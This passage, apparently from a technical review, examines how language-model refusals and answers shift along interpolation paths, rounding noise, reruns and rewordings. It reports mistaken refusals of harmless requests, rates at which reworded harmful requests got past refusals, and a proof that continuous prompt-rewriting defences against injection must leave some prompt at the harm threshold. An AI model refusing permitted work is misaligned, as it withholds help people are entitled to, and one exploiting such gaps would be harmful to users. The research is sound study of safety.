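The crossing point also depends on the length of the answer. Suppose the probability of getting each token right rises linearly from 0.9 at λ = 0 to 1 at λ = 1. A 10-token answer then has a 50% chance of being entirely correct at λ = 0.33, a 100-token answer at λ = 0.93, and a 1,000-token answer at λ = 0.993.

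The same arithmetic was central to a dispute about emergent abilities, skills that seemed to appear suddenly once language models passed a certain size. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the choice of score had produced many of the reported jumps. In their illustration, the loss per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows, so that the probability of a correct token is

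p = exp(−(N/c)^α), with c positive and α negative

If each token is correct with probability p, an exact match on L tokens has a probability of about p^L. This is an approximation because the tokens are not really independent.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports arithmetic tests on the GPT-3 family. Exact-match accuracy on answers of four or five digits rose sharply with model size. When the same outputs were scored by token edit distance, the number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to reach the right answer, the improvement was smooth. With more test problems, even the smallest model beat chance on exact match, so part of the apparent jump came from test sets too small to detect rare correct answers.

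Two scores accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks. One is exact match, and the other gives a point only if the correct option has the highest probability, which is greedy decoding applied to a multiple-choice question. Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some of the reported abilities were products of the analysis, not that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

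*U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) objects to token edit distance as the substitute score because it separates easy questions from hard ones poorly and correlates weakly with exact match, which is usually what people care about. In arithmetic, a single wrong digit can make the answer wrong by 1 or by 7,000.

Other work found sharp changes in continuous scores too. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval. The probability of the correct option and the Brier score, which measures squared error in the probabilities, began to improve only after the pre-training loss fell below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in continuous internal measures.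 A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), finds that continuous scores smooth out some jumps but not others. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested.

These findings are compatible, because token probabilities can change steeply and a score can make that change look even steeper. Researchers can check for this on a path between two configurations by plotting the token probabilities next to the score for the finished text.

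### How an early token settles the reply

The independence assumption fails badly for refusals. Once a reply to the household question has begun "I'm sorry, but I", the rest of the refusal is close to certain, so most of the uncertainty is in the opening words. *SDialog* (2025), a paper on a toolkit for building and studying conversational agents, found that refusals typically open with "I". Replies to harmless requests open in more varied ways, and their most likely first token, "Here", had an average probability of 0.26.

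The first token isn't always decisive, though. In ten greedy refusals that *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) examined, "sorry" was the third token and "cannot" or a similar word was the seventh. The paper also traced the layers at which these words become the model's top prediction, but cautions that this does not identify what causes the refusal. A response that starts like a refusal also doesn't always become one, as with the maths model in the ALIGNBEAM experiments.

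*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) introduces a way to find the tokens that can change a reply's final answer. The method takes one reply, swaps in each probable alternative at each position, samples many continuations and records their final answers. On one trivia question, the correct name was the top answer among GPT-3.5's continuations until token 34, when the distribution collapsed onto a wrong name. Some of the decisive tokens were punctuation marks or spaces. The last tokens of a reply are a poor place to look for uncertainty because the earlier text has nearly fixed them.

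*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) shows such forks between two configurations of one model. In the activations of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the researchers scaled down a direction that encodes how common words are to 0.65 of its full strength. On three maths problems, the greedy solutions began identically and then diverged at a single token. After "There are 4 friends", the original model wrote a comma and then left out the birthday host. The altered model wrote "invited", counted the host and reached the right answer. In all three cases, the new token already ranked second or third in the original model, so the change only had to reorder the leading candidates. The three problems are illustrations and can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

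In reasoning models, the reasoning can determine whether the model refuses before the visible reply starts. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) studied prompts on which some reasoning texts led to refusal and others to compliance, although any one reasoning text nearly always led to the same outcome. The researchers split each reasoning text into sentences and sampled ten completions after each successive sentence to see where the refusal developed. For such a model, the probability that the visible reply starts with "I", given the reasoning, mostly reflects an outcome that the reasoning has already determined.

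### Buridan's Principle and ties

At λ = 1/3 in the three-token example, answering and asking have equal logits, so they are equally probable. *Buridan's Principle* (Lamport, 1984) analyses this kind of tie through the old problem of an ass that starves midway between two bales of hay. The bales are at positions 0 and 1, and A_t(x) is the position at time t of an ass that started at x. An ass that starts at a bale stays there, so A_t(0) = 0 and A_t(1) = 1. If A_t is continuous in x, then for every t, some starting points leave the ass strictly between the bales at time t, even if it has starved by then.

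Lamport concludes that no continuous mechanism can guarantee a discrete decision within a bounded time if its input has a continuous range of values. Most inputs lead to a quick decision, but for any time limit, some inputs take longer.

People often propose adding a rule for what the ass should do when undecided, but Lamport answers that it must then decide whether it is undecided. Similarly, in the example, adding the option of asking for clarification makes the tie between answering and refusing at λ = 0.5 irrelevant but creates two new ties, at 1/3 and 2/3. Random noise doesn't help either, since it is as likely to push the ass into a balanced position as out of one.

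A language model with greedy decoding still never hangs, because it performs a fixed number of operations per token. If two logits are equal, the program applies a tie-breaking rule, such as taking the token that comes first in the vocabulary. That rule is discontinuous, so Lamport's premise does not hold. Lamport makes the same exception for digital computers, which normally decide using stored bits, whose voltages lie in one of two separate ranges. The logits and λ are also stored as bits when the program compares the logits.

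The trade-off behind the principle still applies. If the outputs at the two endpoints differ, no procedure can be continuous in λ, give a discrete output and finish within a fixed time at every λ. For example, greedy decoding fails the first condition, and a program that reports the probabilities without choosing fails the second.

Finite precision also makes ties more common. With exact real numbers, answering and asking tie at a single value of λ. BF16, a common 16-bit number format, can represent only multiples of 0.125 between 16 and 32. Adding 19 to all three logits in the example changes no probabilities, but it moves the tie to a logit of 20. Rounding then makes the two logits equal across a range of λ about 0.02 wide, where the tie-breaking rule determines the reply.

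Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, give the exact condition for a small disturbance to change the greedy token. Let v₁ be the leading token, and let Δz be the change in the logits. Ties aside, v₁ loses its place if and only if some other token v satisfies

Δz(v) − Δz(v₁) > z(v₁) − z(v)

A rival token overtakes the leading token only if its logit rises, relative to the leader's, by more than the leader's margin. The same inequality applies to a step along an interpolation path, where Δz is the change in logits between two values of λ.

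When the same models were run on the same prompts with greedy decoding in BF16 and in FP16, another 16-bit format, between 49% and 100% of the outputs differed, depending on the model and the task. For TinyLlama-1.1B, the two formats produced different texts on 59 of 100 maths problems, and in 30 of those the two leading logits were exactly equal in BF16. The typical disturbance to the difference between two logits was about 0.037. In the three-token example, a disturbance of that size could change the greedy reply anywhere within about 0.006 of λ = 1/3, so if λ were tested in finer steps than that, the measured point of change would reflect rounding error as much as the model's behaviour.

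Many of these differences are harmless. TinyLlama's final answers agreed on 58% of the problems, while the full texts agreed on 41%. But average accuracy can barely change even when results on individual prompts do. With Qwen2.5-3B, 19% of the maths problems went from right to wrong or from wrong to right, while overall accuracy moved only from 27% to 28%.

Even one model in one number format can give different answers to the same prompt. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that a large Qwen3 model, asked about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0, produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The texts differed because the number of requests the server processed together changed the order in which it added numbers,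 and hence the rounding. Making that order independent of the number of requests made all 1,000 texts identical. Higher precision also reduces the variation. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that changes of hardware setting altered over 90% of one reasoning model's greedy outputs in BF16, but only 2.2% in a 32-bit format.

### Graders

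A grader then sorts the text into categories, and this sorting can create a jump or hide one. Suppose the reply to the household question changes from "I can't help with that" to "That isn't something I'll explain". A grader that looks for "I can't" will wrongly record that refusals ended at that point. The phrase search in the safety-basin study can make the same error. If a judge model answers only yes or no and replies gain a little detail at each step along the path, its verdict must switch at some step, even though that step adds no more detail than the others.

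A smoother score uses token probabilities directly. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) adds up the probabilities of a fixed set S of refusal phrases, such as "I cannot" and "I'm not able":

P_refuse(x) = Σ_{y∈S} Π_t p(y_t | x, y_{<t})

Like the full refusal probability, this sum is continuous in λ whenever the token probabilities are. But it misses refusals that open in other ways, and it counts replies that begin with a listed phrase and then comply. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) tested the phrase "I can't" alone as a measure of refusal, using Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 11,000 prompts with labelled replies. The phrase accounted for about 88% of refusals. On a balanced sample, its probability was higher for a refused prompt than for an answered one 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A smooth curve for this score could therefore cross a threshold far from where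 the replies change.

Developers can also build the score into the model. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) describes how to train a model to begin each refusal with a special token, so that one pass through the network gives that token's probability. Developers still have to choose a refusal threshold, but the choice is explicit and doesn't require retraining the model.

### Refusals across repeated runs and rewordings

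In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how often refusals change when the model and the request stay the same. Larsen gave 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using four temperatures, five random seeds per temperature and no top-p cutoff. A judge model labelled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label across the 20 runs.

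A request can fall in that quarter without having a near-even chance of refusal. If a model refuses a request with probability 0.97 on every run, 20 independent runs will include at least one other outcome 46% of the time. Under Larsen's stricter measure, a request is unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies share a label, and 7% to 12% of requests were unstable. These were concentrated where the boundaries of harm are unclear. Of the requests about copyrighted material, 89% were unstable, compared with none of those about self-harm.

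At temperature 1, between 12% and 24% of requests received mixed labels across the five seeds. Between 5% and 12% still did at temperature 0, where the seed should make no difference. Rounding probably explains part of this, since Qwen 2.5 produced five identical texts for only 17.6% of requests and Llama 3.1 for 73.4%. Inconsistent judging explains another part, because 9 of the 154 requests for which Qwen 2.5 produced five identical texts still received mixed labels.

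The choice of judge and categories matters more. On the same 35,005 replies from Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, one judge counted 87% as refusals and another 80%. Averaged over the four models, 24.9% of requests changed label under the three-way scheme. Counting partial answers as compliance lowered the figure to 17.8%, and counting them as refusals lowered it to 11.4%. Much of the instability is therefore movement into and out of partial answers. All four models are small by current standards, and Larsen did not test whether larger ones are steadier.

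Rewording a request produces a similar pattern. In *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, Heverin (2026) took about 65 requests that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had each refused and reworded each one 25 ways. GPT-4o refused 95.6% of the rewordings and GPT-4.1 refused 94.7%, but at least one rewording got a partial or full answer for 27.7% of the original requests with GPT-4o and 31.8% with GPT-4.1.

If every rewording had the same independent chance of getting past a refusal, about 67% of the requests to GPT-4o and 74% of those to GPT-4.1 would have done so at least once. The observed figures were lower, so the changes are concentrated in a minority of requests, and most requests were refused in every wording. Heverin ran each rewording only once, so some of the changes may be run-to-run variation. Some rewordings also changed how much detail the request asked for, so a different reply to those may be reasonable.

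## Moving from one prompt to another inside the model

Heverin's rewordings change a prompt in jumps, because a user must either replace a word or keep it. Blending embeddings or activations allows smaller changes, such as moving 10% of the way from one prompt to another. Experiments with fruit, arithmetic and ordinary sentences have produced curves that range from nearly straight to nearly step-shaped. These experiments provide only indirect evidence on the household question, because they don't measure refusal and almost no point on their paths corresponds to any text.

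### Between apples and bananas

Marro and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B "Are ★ red?", where ★ was a blend of the embeddings of "apples" and "bananas". The answer moved smoothly from "yes" at the apples end to "no" at the bananas end. When asked whether ★ are a fruit, the model answered "yes" along the whole path. They also asked models to repeat the word ★, and the only words to gain much probability were related to apples or bananas, so the midpoint doesn't seem to be the embedding of a third fruit.

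The result was less expected for the prompt "The most common colour for ★ is", where ★ moved from apples to bananas. The answer should presumably change from red to yellow, but in Llama 3, Gemma 1, Mistral and to some extent Gemma 2, green came in between. Marro and colleagues conclude that these models represent a fruit between apples and bananas that is neither red nor yellow.

There may be a simpler explanation. Some apples are green and so are unripe bananas, so the model probably assigns green some probability for both words. Suppose it assigns red 0.70, green 0.25 and yellow 0.05 for "apples", and the same with red and yellow swapped for "bananas". The halfway geometric mixture then gives green 0.40 and the other two colours 0.30 each. The network doesn't combine its outputs by that formula, but the example shows that green can become the most likely colour at the midpoint without any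 new concept, much as asking for clarification did in the three-token example. Backour's blends of words such as blood, grass and sky produced no such compromise, perhaps because they have no obvious colour in common.

Marro and colleagues tested how often a blend goes outside the range of its endpoints. They took 50 pairs of objects and asked four yes-or-no questions about each pair, one about a property of both objects, two about a property of only one, and one about a property of neither. They then moved from one object to the other in 40 steps. In 21% of the usable cases, the probability of "yes" or "no" went at least 0.05 outside the range between its two endpoint values. This happened in 32% of cases for Llama 3 and 10% for Gemma 2.

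They also divided the steepest slope on each curve by the curve's total range. A straight line scores 1, and the average over six models was 6.2. At that slope, the whole change would take about 16% of the path, so even the curves that look smooth contain steep stretches. The average probably overstates how steep the curves are when the answer really changes, because half of the questions have the same right answer for both objects, and dividing by a very small range makes minor wobbles look steep.

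Blending two prompts position by position requires them to have the same number of tokens. Only 59% of the cases were usable, even though the paired prompts differed in a single word, because some models split one object's name into more tokens than the other's. Two ordinary requests would rarely match in length, and if they did, the blend at a given position might average a verb with a preposition.

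Marro and colleagues also varied how long a token lasts. Attention weights each earlier token by the exponential of a score. They multiplied this weight by a duration, normally 1, and moved the token positions closer together to match. As they reduced the duration of four copies of "apple", Llama 3's most likely answer for the number of fruits mentioned fell from 4 to 3, then 2, then 1. Across 200 counting tasks, the models gave on average 2.9 times as many different top answers as they would have if duration made no difference.

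### From addition to subtraction

Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, applied the same kind of blending to an instruction, moving Qwen3-4B from "Perform addition modulo 17." to "Perform subtraction modulo 17." Modulo 17 means keeping only the remainder after division by 17. Both instructions are seven tokens long and differ only in the name of the operation, so the path runs from "addition" to "subtraction". Each prompt also contained between 1 and 32 worked examples of addition, and a final problem for which adding, subtracting and multiplying give different answers, so the instruction contradicts the examples near the subtraction end.

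A second path started from the same addition instruction and ended at artificial vectors that don't correspond to any instruction, each the same length as the embedding it replaced. With two paths, 21 values of λ, six example counts and eight prompts per count, the experiment covers 2,016 points. Feeding in the vectors gave exactly the same logits as feeding in the text at the addition end of both paths and at the subtraction end of the first.

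Tong and colleagues define the sensitivity between neighbouring points j and j + 1 as

L_j = |log p(y* | λ_{j+1}) − log p(y* | λ_j)| / ‖E(λ_{j+1}) − E(λ_j)‖

Here y* is the correct answer to the addition and E(λ) is the blended instruction. The numerator is the change in the answer's log-probability, and the denominator is the distance the input moved. They averaged this over three stretches of each path:

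| Path from the addition instruction | λ from 0 to 0.25 | λ from 0.25 to 0.75 | λ from 0.75 to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To the subtraction instruction | 3.7 | 20.7 | 7.5 |
| To artificial vectors | 1.2 | 6.8 | 3.4 |

The middle is about 5.6 times as sensitive as the start on both paths. Tong and colleagues repeated the calculation with two other scores, the probability of a wrong answer among the three candidates and the log-odds of subtraction over addition. These gave ratios from 4.7 to 7.1.

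All steps on a path are equally long, so the averages also show how the change is distributed along the path. On the path to subtraction, the middle half accounts for 79% of the total movement in the correct answer's log-probability and 88% of the movement in the probability of a wrong answer. If the change were even, both figures would be 50%.

Tong and colleagues describe a smooth neighbourhood around the familiar instruction and a sensitive transition between it and other interpretations. But the path to artificial vectors is just as sensitive in its middle, relative to its start, even though it leads to no competing task. A sensitive middle is therefore weak evidence of a boundary between two instructions. The averages also cover half the path and 48 prompts, so they can't distinguish a jump within one step from a steady climb over ten. They also don't show the λ at which subtraction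 overtakes addition, if it does.

The experiment belongs to a theory of how worked examples compensate for an unfamiliar instruction. In schematic form, the theory bounds the error by

β · exp(−αN + L·D)

where N is the number of examples, α is the evidence each one gives about the intended task, D is the distance from a familiar instruction to the unfamiliar one, and L bounds the sensitivity along the path between them. The constant β covers effects that don't depend on N. If L·D were 10 and α were 0.5, the first 20 examples would only cancel the cost of the unfamiliar wording, and later ones would reduce the error further. The bound applies to an idealised predictor, and the real model's departure from that predictor adds to the error.

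Tong and colleagues tested one consequence of the theory on real text with a larger Qwen3 model. When every worked addition used "×" instead of "+", the probabilities of the correct digits were unstable at first and settled as the number of examples grew. When the wrong symbol varied from one example to the next, the probabilities were still erratic with close to 50 examples. These results fit the theory, but the experiment didn't test whether sensitivity measured between two instructions predicts anything about a third.

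### Stable regions

The best-known curves of this kind come from work on activations. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak and colleagues blended two prompts' activations, A and B, at the last position of the residual stream (the running sum) after the first layer. They measured how far the final layer's output had moved from the output for the first prompt:

d(λ) = ‖F(A + λ(B − A)) − F(A)‖

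F stands for all the layers after the first. Each curve plots d(λ)/d(1) at 50 values of λ, so it ends at 1.

One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very", where the most likely next word is "quiet", and the same prompt with "in" instead of "very", where it is "a". In Qwen2-0.5B, the curves for this pair and two others like it stayed nearly flat, jumped, and were nearly flat again. The difference in logits between the two prompts' top predictions changed in a similar way. For pairs with similar meanings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the curve was close to a straight line.

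Janiak and colleagues infer that activation space divides into stable regions within which the output barely changes, with similar prompts in the same region and dissimilar prompts in different ones. However, dividing by d(1) removes the size of the change, so a straight curve shows only that the output changed at a steady rate, not by how much. The contrast between similar and dissimilar pairs was weaker in the larger Qwen2 models. Janiak and colleagues suggest that more capable models make more precise predictions even for very similar prompts.

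They then ran 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books through models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The median steepest slope grew with model size and over training, starting from nearly straight curves in untrained networks. Maps of the plane through three prompts' activations in OLMo-7B showed a similar change over training, as a gradual blend of outputs separated into distinct areas with increasingly sharp borders.

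The "very" and "in" prompts share every token before the last, so at λ = 1 the altered run is identical to the run on the second prompt. In the larger experiment, which uses unrelated passages, the last position at λ = 1 has the second passage's activation while the earlier positions still have the first passage's. No real prompt produces that combination, so the larger experiment shows how sharply the output responds to a changed activation, not how a model moves between two texts.

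No single switch in the network produces the jump. Feed-forward blocks contain many gates that are either mostly open or mostly closed. Between dissimilar prompts, hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer changed sign, but the output made only one visible jump. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

### How the layers sharpen a change

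A later forum post, *Activation Plateaus* (2025), traces the jump through the network by repeating the experiment in GPT-2 Large, an old model with 36 layers, and recording the curve after every layer. It reports that each layer flattens the flat parts a little more and steepens the part between them. The number of layers between the blend and the measurement matters most. The effect compounds over layers in the same way that it compounds over generated tokens in Backour's repeated process. If each of 35 layers steepened the boundary by only 10%, together they would make it 28 times as steep.

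The post also attributes the plateaus to the feed-forward blocks. The plateaus disappeared when the researchers held every feed-forward block's output at its average over the path, but the curve hardly changed when they did the same to the attention blocks. A version of the model without its usual normalisation step gave almost identical curves, so the plateaus don't depend on that step.

*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) found a related effect after adding a steering vector to a model's activations. Over the following layers, the activations became more like those of the unaltered run, and the component along the added vector shrank exponentially. A network that damps small disturbances in this way will have flat stretches near its usual activations.

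The amount of damping depends on the direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, turned an activation towards a chosen direction while keeping its length fixed, and recorded the angle at which the response passed a threshold. They compared directions that stand for a recognisable concept, such as wealth or gender, with even mixtures of two such directions. If x and y are the amounts of each concept at which the threshold is crossed, each divided by the amount needed on its own, the results fit

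x^p + y^p = 1

If p is 2, the model responds to a mixture as readily as to a pure concept. For wealth and gender in Gemma-2-9B, p was 2.40, so an even mixture had to go about 6% further than a pure concept to leave the plateau. For random directions, p was close to 2. The difference is modest, but for concept directions p averaged above 2 in all six models tested, which came from different families.

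So the width of a plateau depends on the direction in which the activation moves as well as on the prompt. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B, which makes it less likely that the whole Gemma family is an exception, although they moved away from one activation instead of between two prompts.

They suggest that plateaus are a form of error correction. A network that stores more concepts than it has dimensions must suppress the interference between them while still responding to the concepts themselves. They also allow for other explanations. For example, natural activations may occupy a small, curved part of the available space, and the network may push slightly unnatural ones back towards it. In that case, the model would treat blends on a plateau as the nearest natural activation, and the jump would occur where the nearest natural activation changes.

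### Points that correspond to no text

Training adjusts a model's predictions on text but doesn't directly constrain them at points between token embeddings, as Tong and colleagues acknowledge about their own paths. Suppose someone adds a component that outputs zero at every real token embedding and large values in between. The new model gives the same probabilities as the old one for every prompt that anyone can type, but its interpolation curves can have almost any shape. A model's behaviour on text therefore doesn't determine its behaviour between texts, nor can we infer its behaviour on text from its behaviour in between.

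*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) uses a similar construction to test methods for detecting misleading edits. The researchers add pathways to real models. These pathways have no effect on the benchmark prompts but can change the result when someone edits the activations. Because the researchers know which edits are misleading, they can score the detection methods. Ordinary training doesn't add such pathways deliberately, but there is no guarantee that it avoids creating them.

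In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that three common ways of editing activations all produce states outside the model's natural range. How much this matters, they say, depends on the conclusion being drawn. Some departures are harmless because the later layers ignore them. Others activate pathways that real inputs don't use, so the model may produce the expected answer for a different reason, or change in ways the experiment doesn't measure. We can say that the answer changes at λ = 0.6 on an interpolation path whatever the midpoint is like, but to claim that the model uses this boundary when it reads real prompts, we need evidence that the midpoint resembles something real prompts produce.

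A straight line can easily fail that requirement. If natural activations formed a ring rather than a filled disc, the line between opposite sides would pass through the hole. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, studied such a case in Llama 3.1 8B. For questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", the activations for the seven answers lie in order around a loop.

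Wurgaft and colleagues moved the activation from one day to another by two routes, with 50 points on each. Along a curve fitted to the loop, the probability passed through the days in order, for example from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that are not neighbours. Months, letters and ages gave similar results. Near the midpoint of some straight paths, unrelated words were more probable than any of the possible answers. So a jump can result from the researchers' choice of a straight path, and a different path between the same endpoints can produce a series of smaller, orderly changes instead.

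A score, such as the average prediction, can also look right while the rest of the output is wrong. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) steers a model from predicting numbers centred on 300 to predicting numbers centred on 700, with a standard deviation of 100 in both cases. On a straight path, the predictions had spread much more widely than in the natural case by the time their average reached 500. Following the curve of natural activations kept the spread close to 100.

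These problems are probably worse for embeddings than for activations. Token embeddings are so far apart that a blend close to "addition" does not match any other word. A flat stretch around a prompt's embeddings therefore contains no rewordings of that prompt and is weak evidence of how the model would handle one. An activation depends on all the preceding text, so real text can produce vastly more activations than there are token embeddings, and some other prompt may produce one close to the blend. Researchers could check this by searching a large collection of text for the activation nearest to each point on the path.

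The value of λ at a crossing needs similar caution. When Janiak and colleagues blended activations after the seventh layer instead of the first, the curves were smoother but still had a clear jump. Because the layers are not linear, a blend that is halfway between two prompts at one layer usually isn't halfway at the next. A crossing at λ = 0.6 is a position on one line at one layer, and doesn't mean that the model represents the midpoint as closer to the first prompt.

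Developers sometimes train a soft prompt, a set of vectors that need not match any tokens and are placed before the user's text. A model that accepts such vectors can receive inputs that lie between token embeddings, so its behaviour there matters in its own right.

### Refusal along a series of real prompts

Marro and colleagues, Tong and colleagues, and Janiak and colleagues measured answers about objects, sums and next-word predictions, but not refusal. Refusal comes from separate training, so it might change more or less abruptly than an answer about the colour of a fruit. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) measures refusal as steering strength increases, not as the model's internal state is moved from one prompt to another.

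Other studies avoid unnatural inputs by measuring refusal over a series of real texts. *RefusalBench* (2025) tests whether models decline to answer when the passage supplied with a question is flawed, for instance because it is less detailed than the question requires. The flaws come in three intensities, and the refusals are for lack of reliable information rather than for safety. In one of the two test sets, GPT-4o refused 62.8% of the questions at low intensity and o4-mini refused 17.8%, but at high intensity o4-mini refused about as often as GPT-4o.

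Refusal rose with intensity in every model, most steeply between low and medium, by 47 percentage points on average. On the test set with several documents per question, GPT-4o's rate rose by only one point between medium and high. The paper suggests that models have a critical threshold for detecting a flawed passage. A steep rise followed by a flat stretch would fit that, but three levels are too few to locate a threshold. The researchers also defined the levels themselves, and the texts may differ more between low and medium than between medium and high.

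*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) is closer to the household question because it studies harmless requests that models refuse by mistake. The researchers took harmful requests from safety training and removed the harmful wording. The remaining text, such as a harmless event or a plea for help, could still trigger a refusal. They then reworded this text at three levels, each less similar to the original request, and the refusal rate fell.

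They also compared the activations of harmless test questions with those of the remainders. The model was more likely to refuse questions whose activations were closer to those of the remainders. The distance between two prompts' activations therefore gives some information about refusal, at least when both prompts are real text.

Researchers could test interpolation directly with the same material. They would take a harmless question that a model wrongly refuses and a rewording of equal length that it answers, blend the two, and record the λ at which the model stops refusing. They would then write many more rewordings of the refused question and count how many the model answers. Repeating this for many questions would show whether an early crossing predicts that the model answers more of the rewordings. If it doesn't, the crossing point would describe only how the model responds to blended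 inputs.

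## A theorem about defences that rewrite prompts continuously

In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) study defences that rewrite each prompt before the model reads it. Their concern is prompt injection, in which text from an untrusted source, such as a web page, contains instructions that the model may follow. They prove that no such defence can at once be continuous, leave every safe prompt unchanged and make every result safe. The points between prompts, which correspond to no text, are central to this theorem. They checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies each step, so the conclusion follows from the assumptions. It is less clear that real prompts and defences satisfy those assumptions.

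### Why one prompt must get through

Let X be the space of prompts, and let f(x) be a continuous score for how harmful the model's behaviour is on prompt x. For a threshold τ, a prompt is safe if f(x) < τ and unsafe if f(x) > τ. Prompts that score exactly τ form the boundary. The defence is a function D from X to X, and the model receives D(x) in place of x. For example, D might turn a request for instructions for making a dangerous gas into a question about which products not to mix.

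Bhatt and colleagues want D to have three properties:

- Continuity: prompts that are close together have rewrites that are close together.
- Utility preservation: D(x) = x for every safe x.
- Completeness: f(D(x)) < τ for every x.

Suppose D is continuous and preserves utility, and take a path x(λ) from a safe prompt to an unsafe one. The score starts below τ and ends above it, so by the intermediate value theorem it equals τ somewhere. Let z be the first such point. Every point before z on the path is safe, so D leaves it unchanged. These points approach z, so D(z) = z by continuity. The score after the defence is then f(z) = τ, which is not below τ, so D is not complete.

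Bhatt and colleagues call this boundary fixation. Their version requires only a connected space (one that doesn't split into two separate open pieces), not a path. D leaves every limit of safe prompts unchanged. In a connected space that also contains unsafe prompts, at least one of those limits lies outside the safe region, and it must score exactly τ.

The simplest example is f(x) = x on the interval from 0 to 1, with τ = 0.5. Utility preservation requires D(x) = x for every x below 0.5, so continuity forces D(0.5) = 0.5. A discontinuous defence can avoid this. If D(x) = x below 0.5 and D(x) = 0 from 0.5 upwards, every result is safe and every safe prompt is unchanged. A constant defence, such as D(x) = 0.2, is continuous and complete but replaces every prompt with the same one.

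### How much harm the failure allows

In this example, the failure can be very small. The continuous defence D(x) = min(x, 0.5) leaves safe prompts alone and moves every unsafe prompt to the threshold, so no result scores above 0.5. Replacing 0.5 with 0.49 in the formula makes every result safe, and the only safe prompts it alters are those that score between 0.49 and 0.5. *The Engineering Prescription*, a page on the project's website, therefore advises developers to choose τ so that a reply at the threshold is harmless, such as a polite refusal.

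A different arrangement of prompts can make the failure much worse. Suppose the prompts near 0 and near 1 are safe and those in the middle are unsafe. Then D(0) = 0 and D(1) = 1, so a continuous D takes every value in between and rewrites some prompt into the most harmful one in the space. Boundary fixation applies to both arrangements, but it guarantees only that some rewritten prompt is at the threshold.

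Two further results try to say more, at the cost of extra assumptions. The first requires a distance between prompts and limits on how fast f and D can change. If f changes by at most L per unit of distance, and D stretches distances by a factor of at most K, then

f(D(x)) ≥ τ − L · K · d(x, z)

where d(x, z) is the distance from x to the unchanged boundary point z. Since D(z) = z, the rewrite D(x) lies within K · d(x, z) of z, and over that distance f can fall by at most L times as much. With L = 2 and K = 1.5, a prompt 0.01 away from z scores at least τ − 0.03 after the defence. That may still be safe. The inequality limits how far below the threshold the defence can push nearby prompts, and doesn't show that any of them stays above it.

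The other result does show that some prompts remain unsafe. It uses a constant ℓ, the fastest rate at which f changes between a prompt and its rewrite. D moves x by at most (K + 1) · d(x, z), so it lowers the score by at most ℓ(K + 1) · d(x, z). Any prompt that satisfies

f(x) > τ + ℓ(K + 1) · d(x, z)

therefore stays unsafe. Such prompts exist if the score rises from z in some direction with a slope G greater than ℓ(K + 1), and they then fill a region with positive volume.

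This condition is demanding. K is at least 1, because D leaves safe prompts unchanged, so G must be more than twice ℓ. The theorem therefore applies only if the defence always moves prompts in directions where the score changes less than half as fast as it does at its steepest. If the defence moves even one prompt straight down the steepest slope, ℓ equals L. No slope exceeds L, so the condition fails and the theorem doesn't guarantee an unsafe region. A designer can also avoid the guarantee by raising K, which lets D treat nearby prompts more differently. With G = 5 and ℓ = 1, the guarantee disappears once K reaches 4.

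Boundary fixation still occurs when a defence rewrites prompts at random, provided the expected score after rewriting varies continuously with the prompt and equals the original score on safe prompts. Some boundary prompt then has an expected score of exactly τ, so its rewrites either always score τ or sometimes score above it. In a conversation, the basic theorem applies separately to each turn where the score and defence meet its assumptions.

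### From scored prompts to a continuous function

The prompts users type form a discrete set, which is not connected. Every function on a discrete set is continuous, including one that swaps each unsafe prompt for a safe one. The theorem therefore needs a larger, connected space, such as the space of embeddings. A continuous defence on a connected space that always produced real text would have to produce the same text for every input, for the same reason that greedy text changes in jumps along a path. A model that rewrites text into other text therefore doesn't fit the theorem's description.

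*Formal Framework*, another page on the website, defends continuity as a mild requirement that almost identical prompts get almost the same treatment. Its examples are a tokenizer that varies continuously with edits, a classifier with a continuous logit, and rewriting based on embeddings. A tokenizer's output can't vary continuously because it is discrete. A classifier's logit can be continuous, but a guard that blocks everything above a cutoff is discontinuous at that cutoff. Rewriting embeddings could be continuous if the model receives the rewritten vectors directly.

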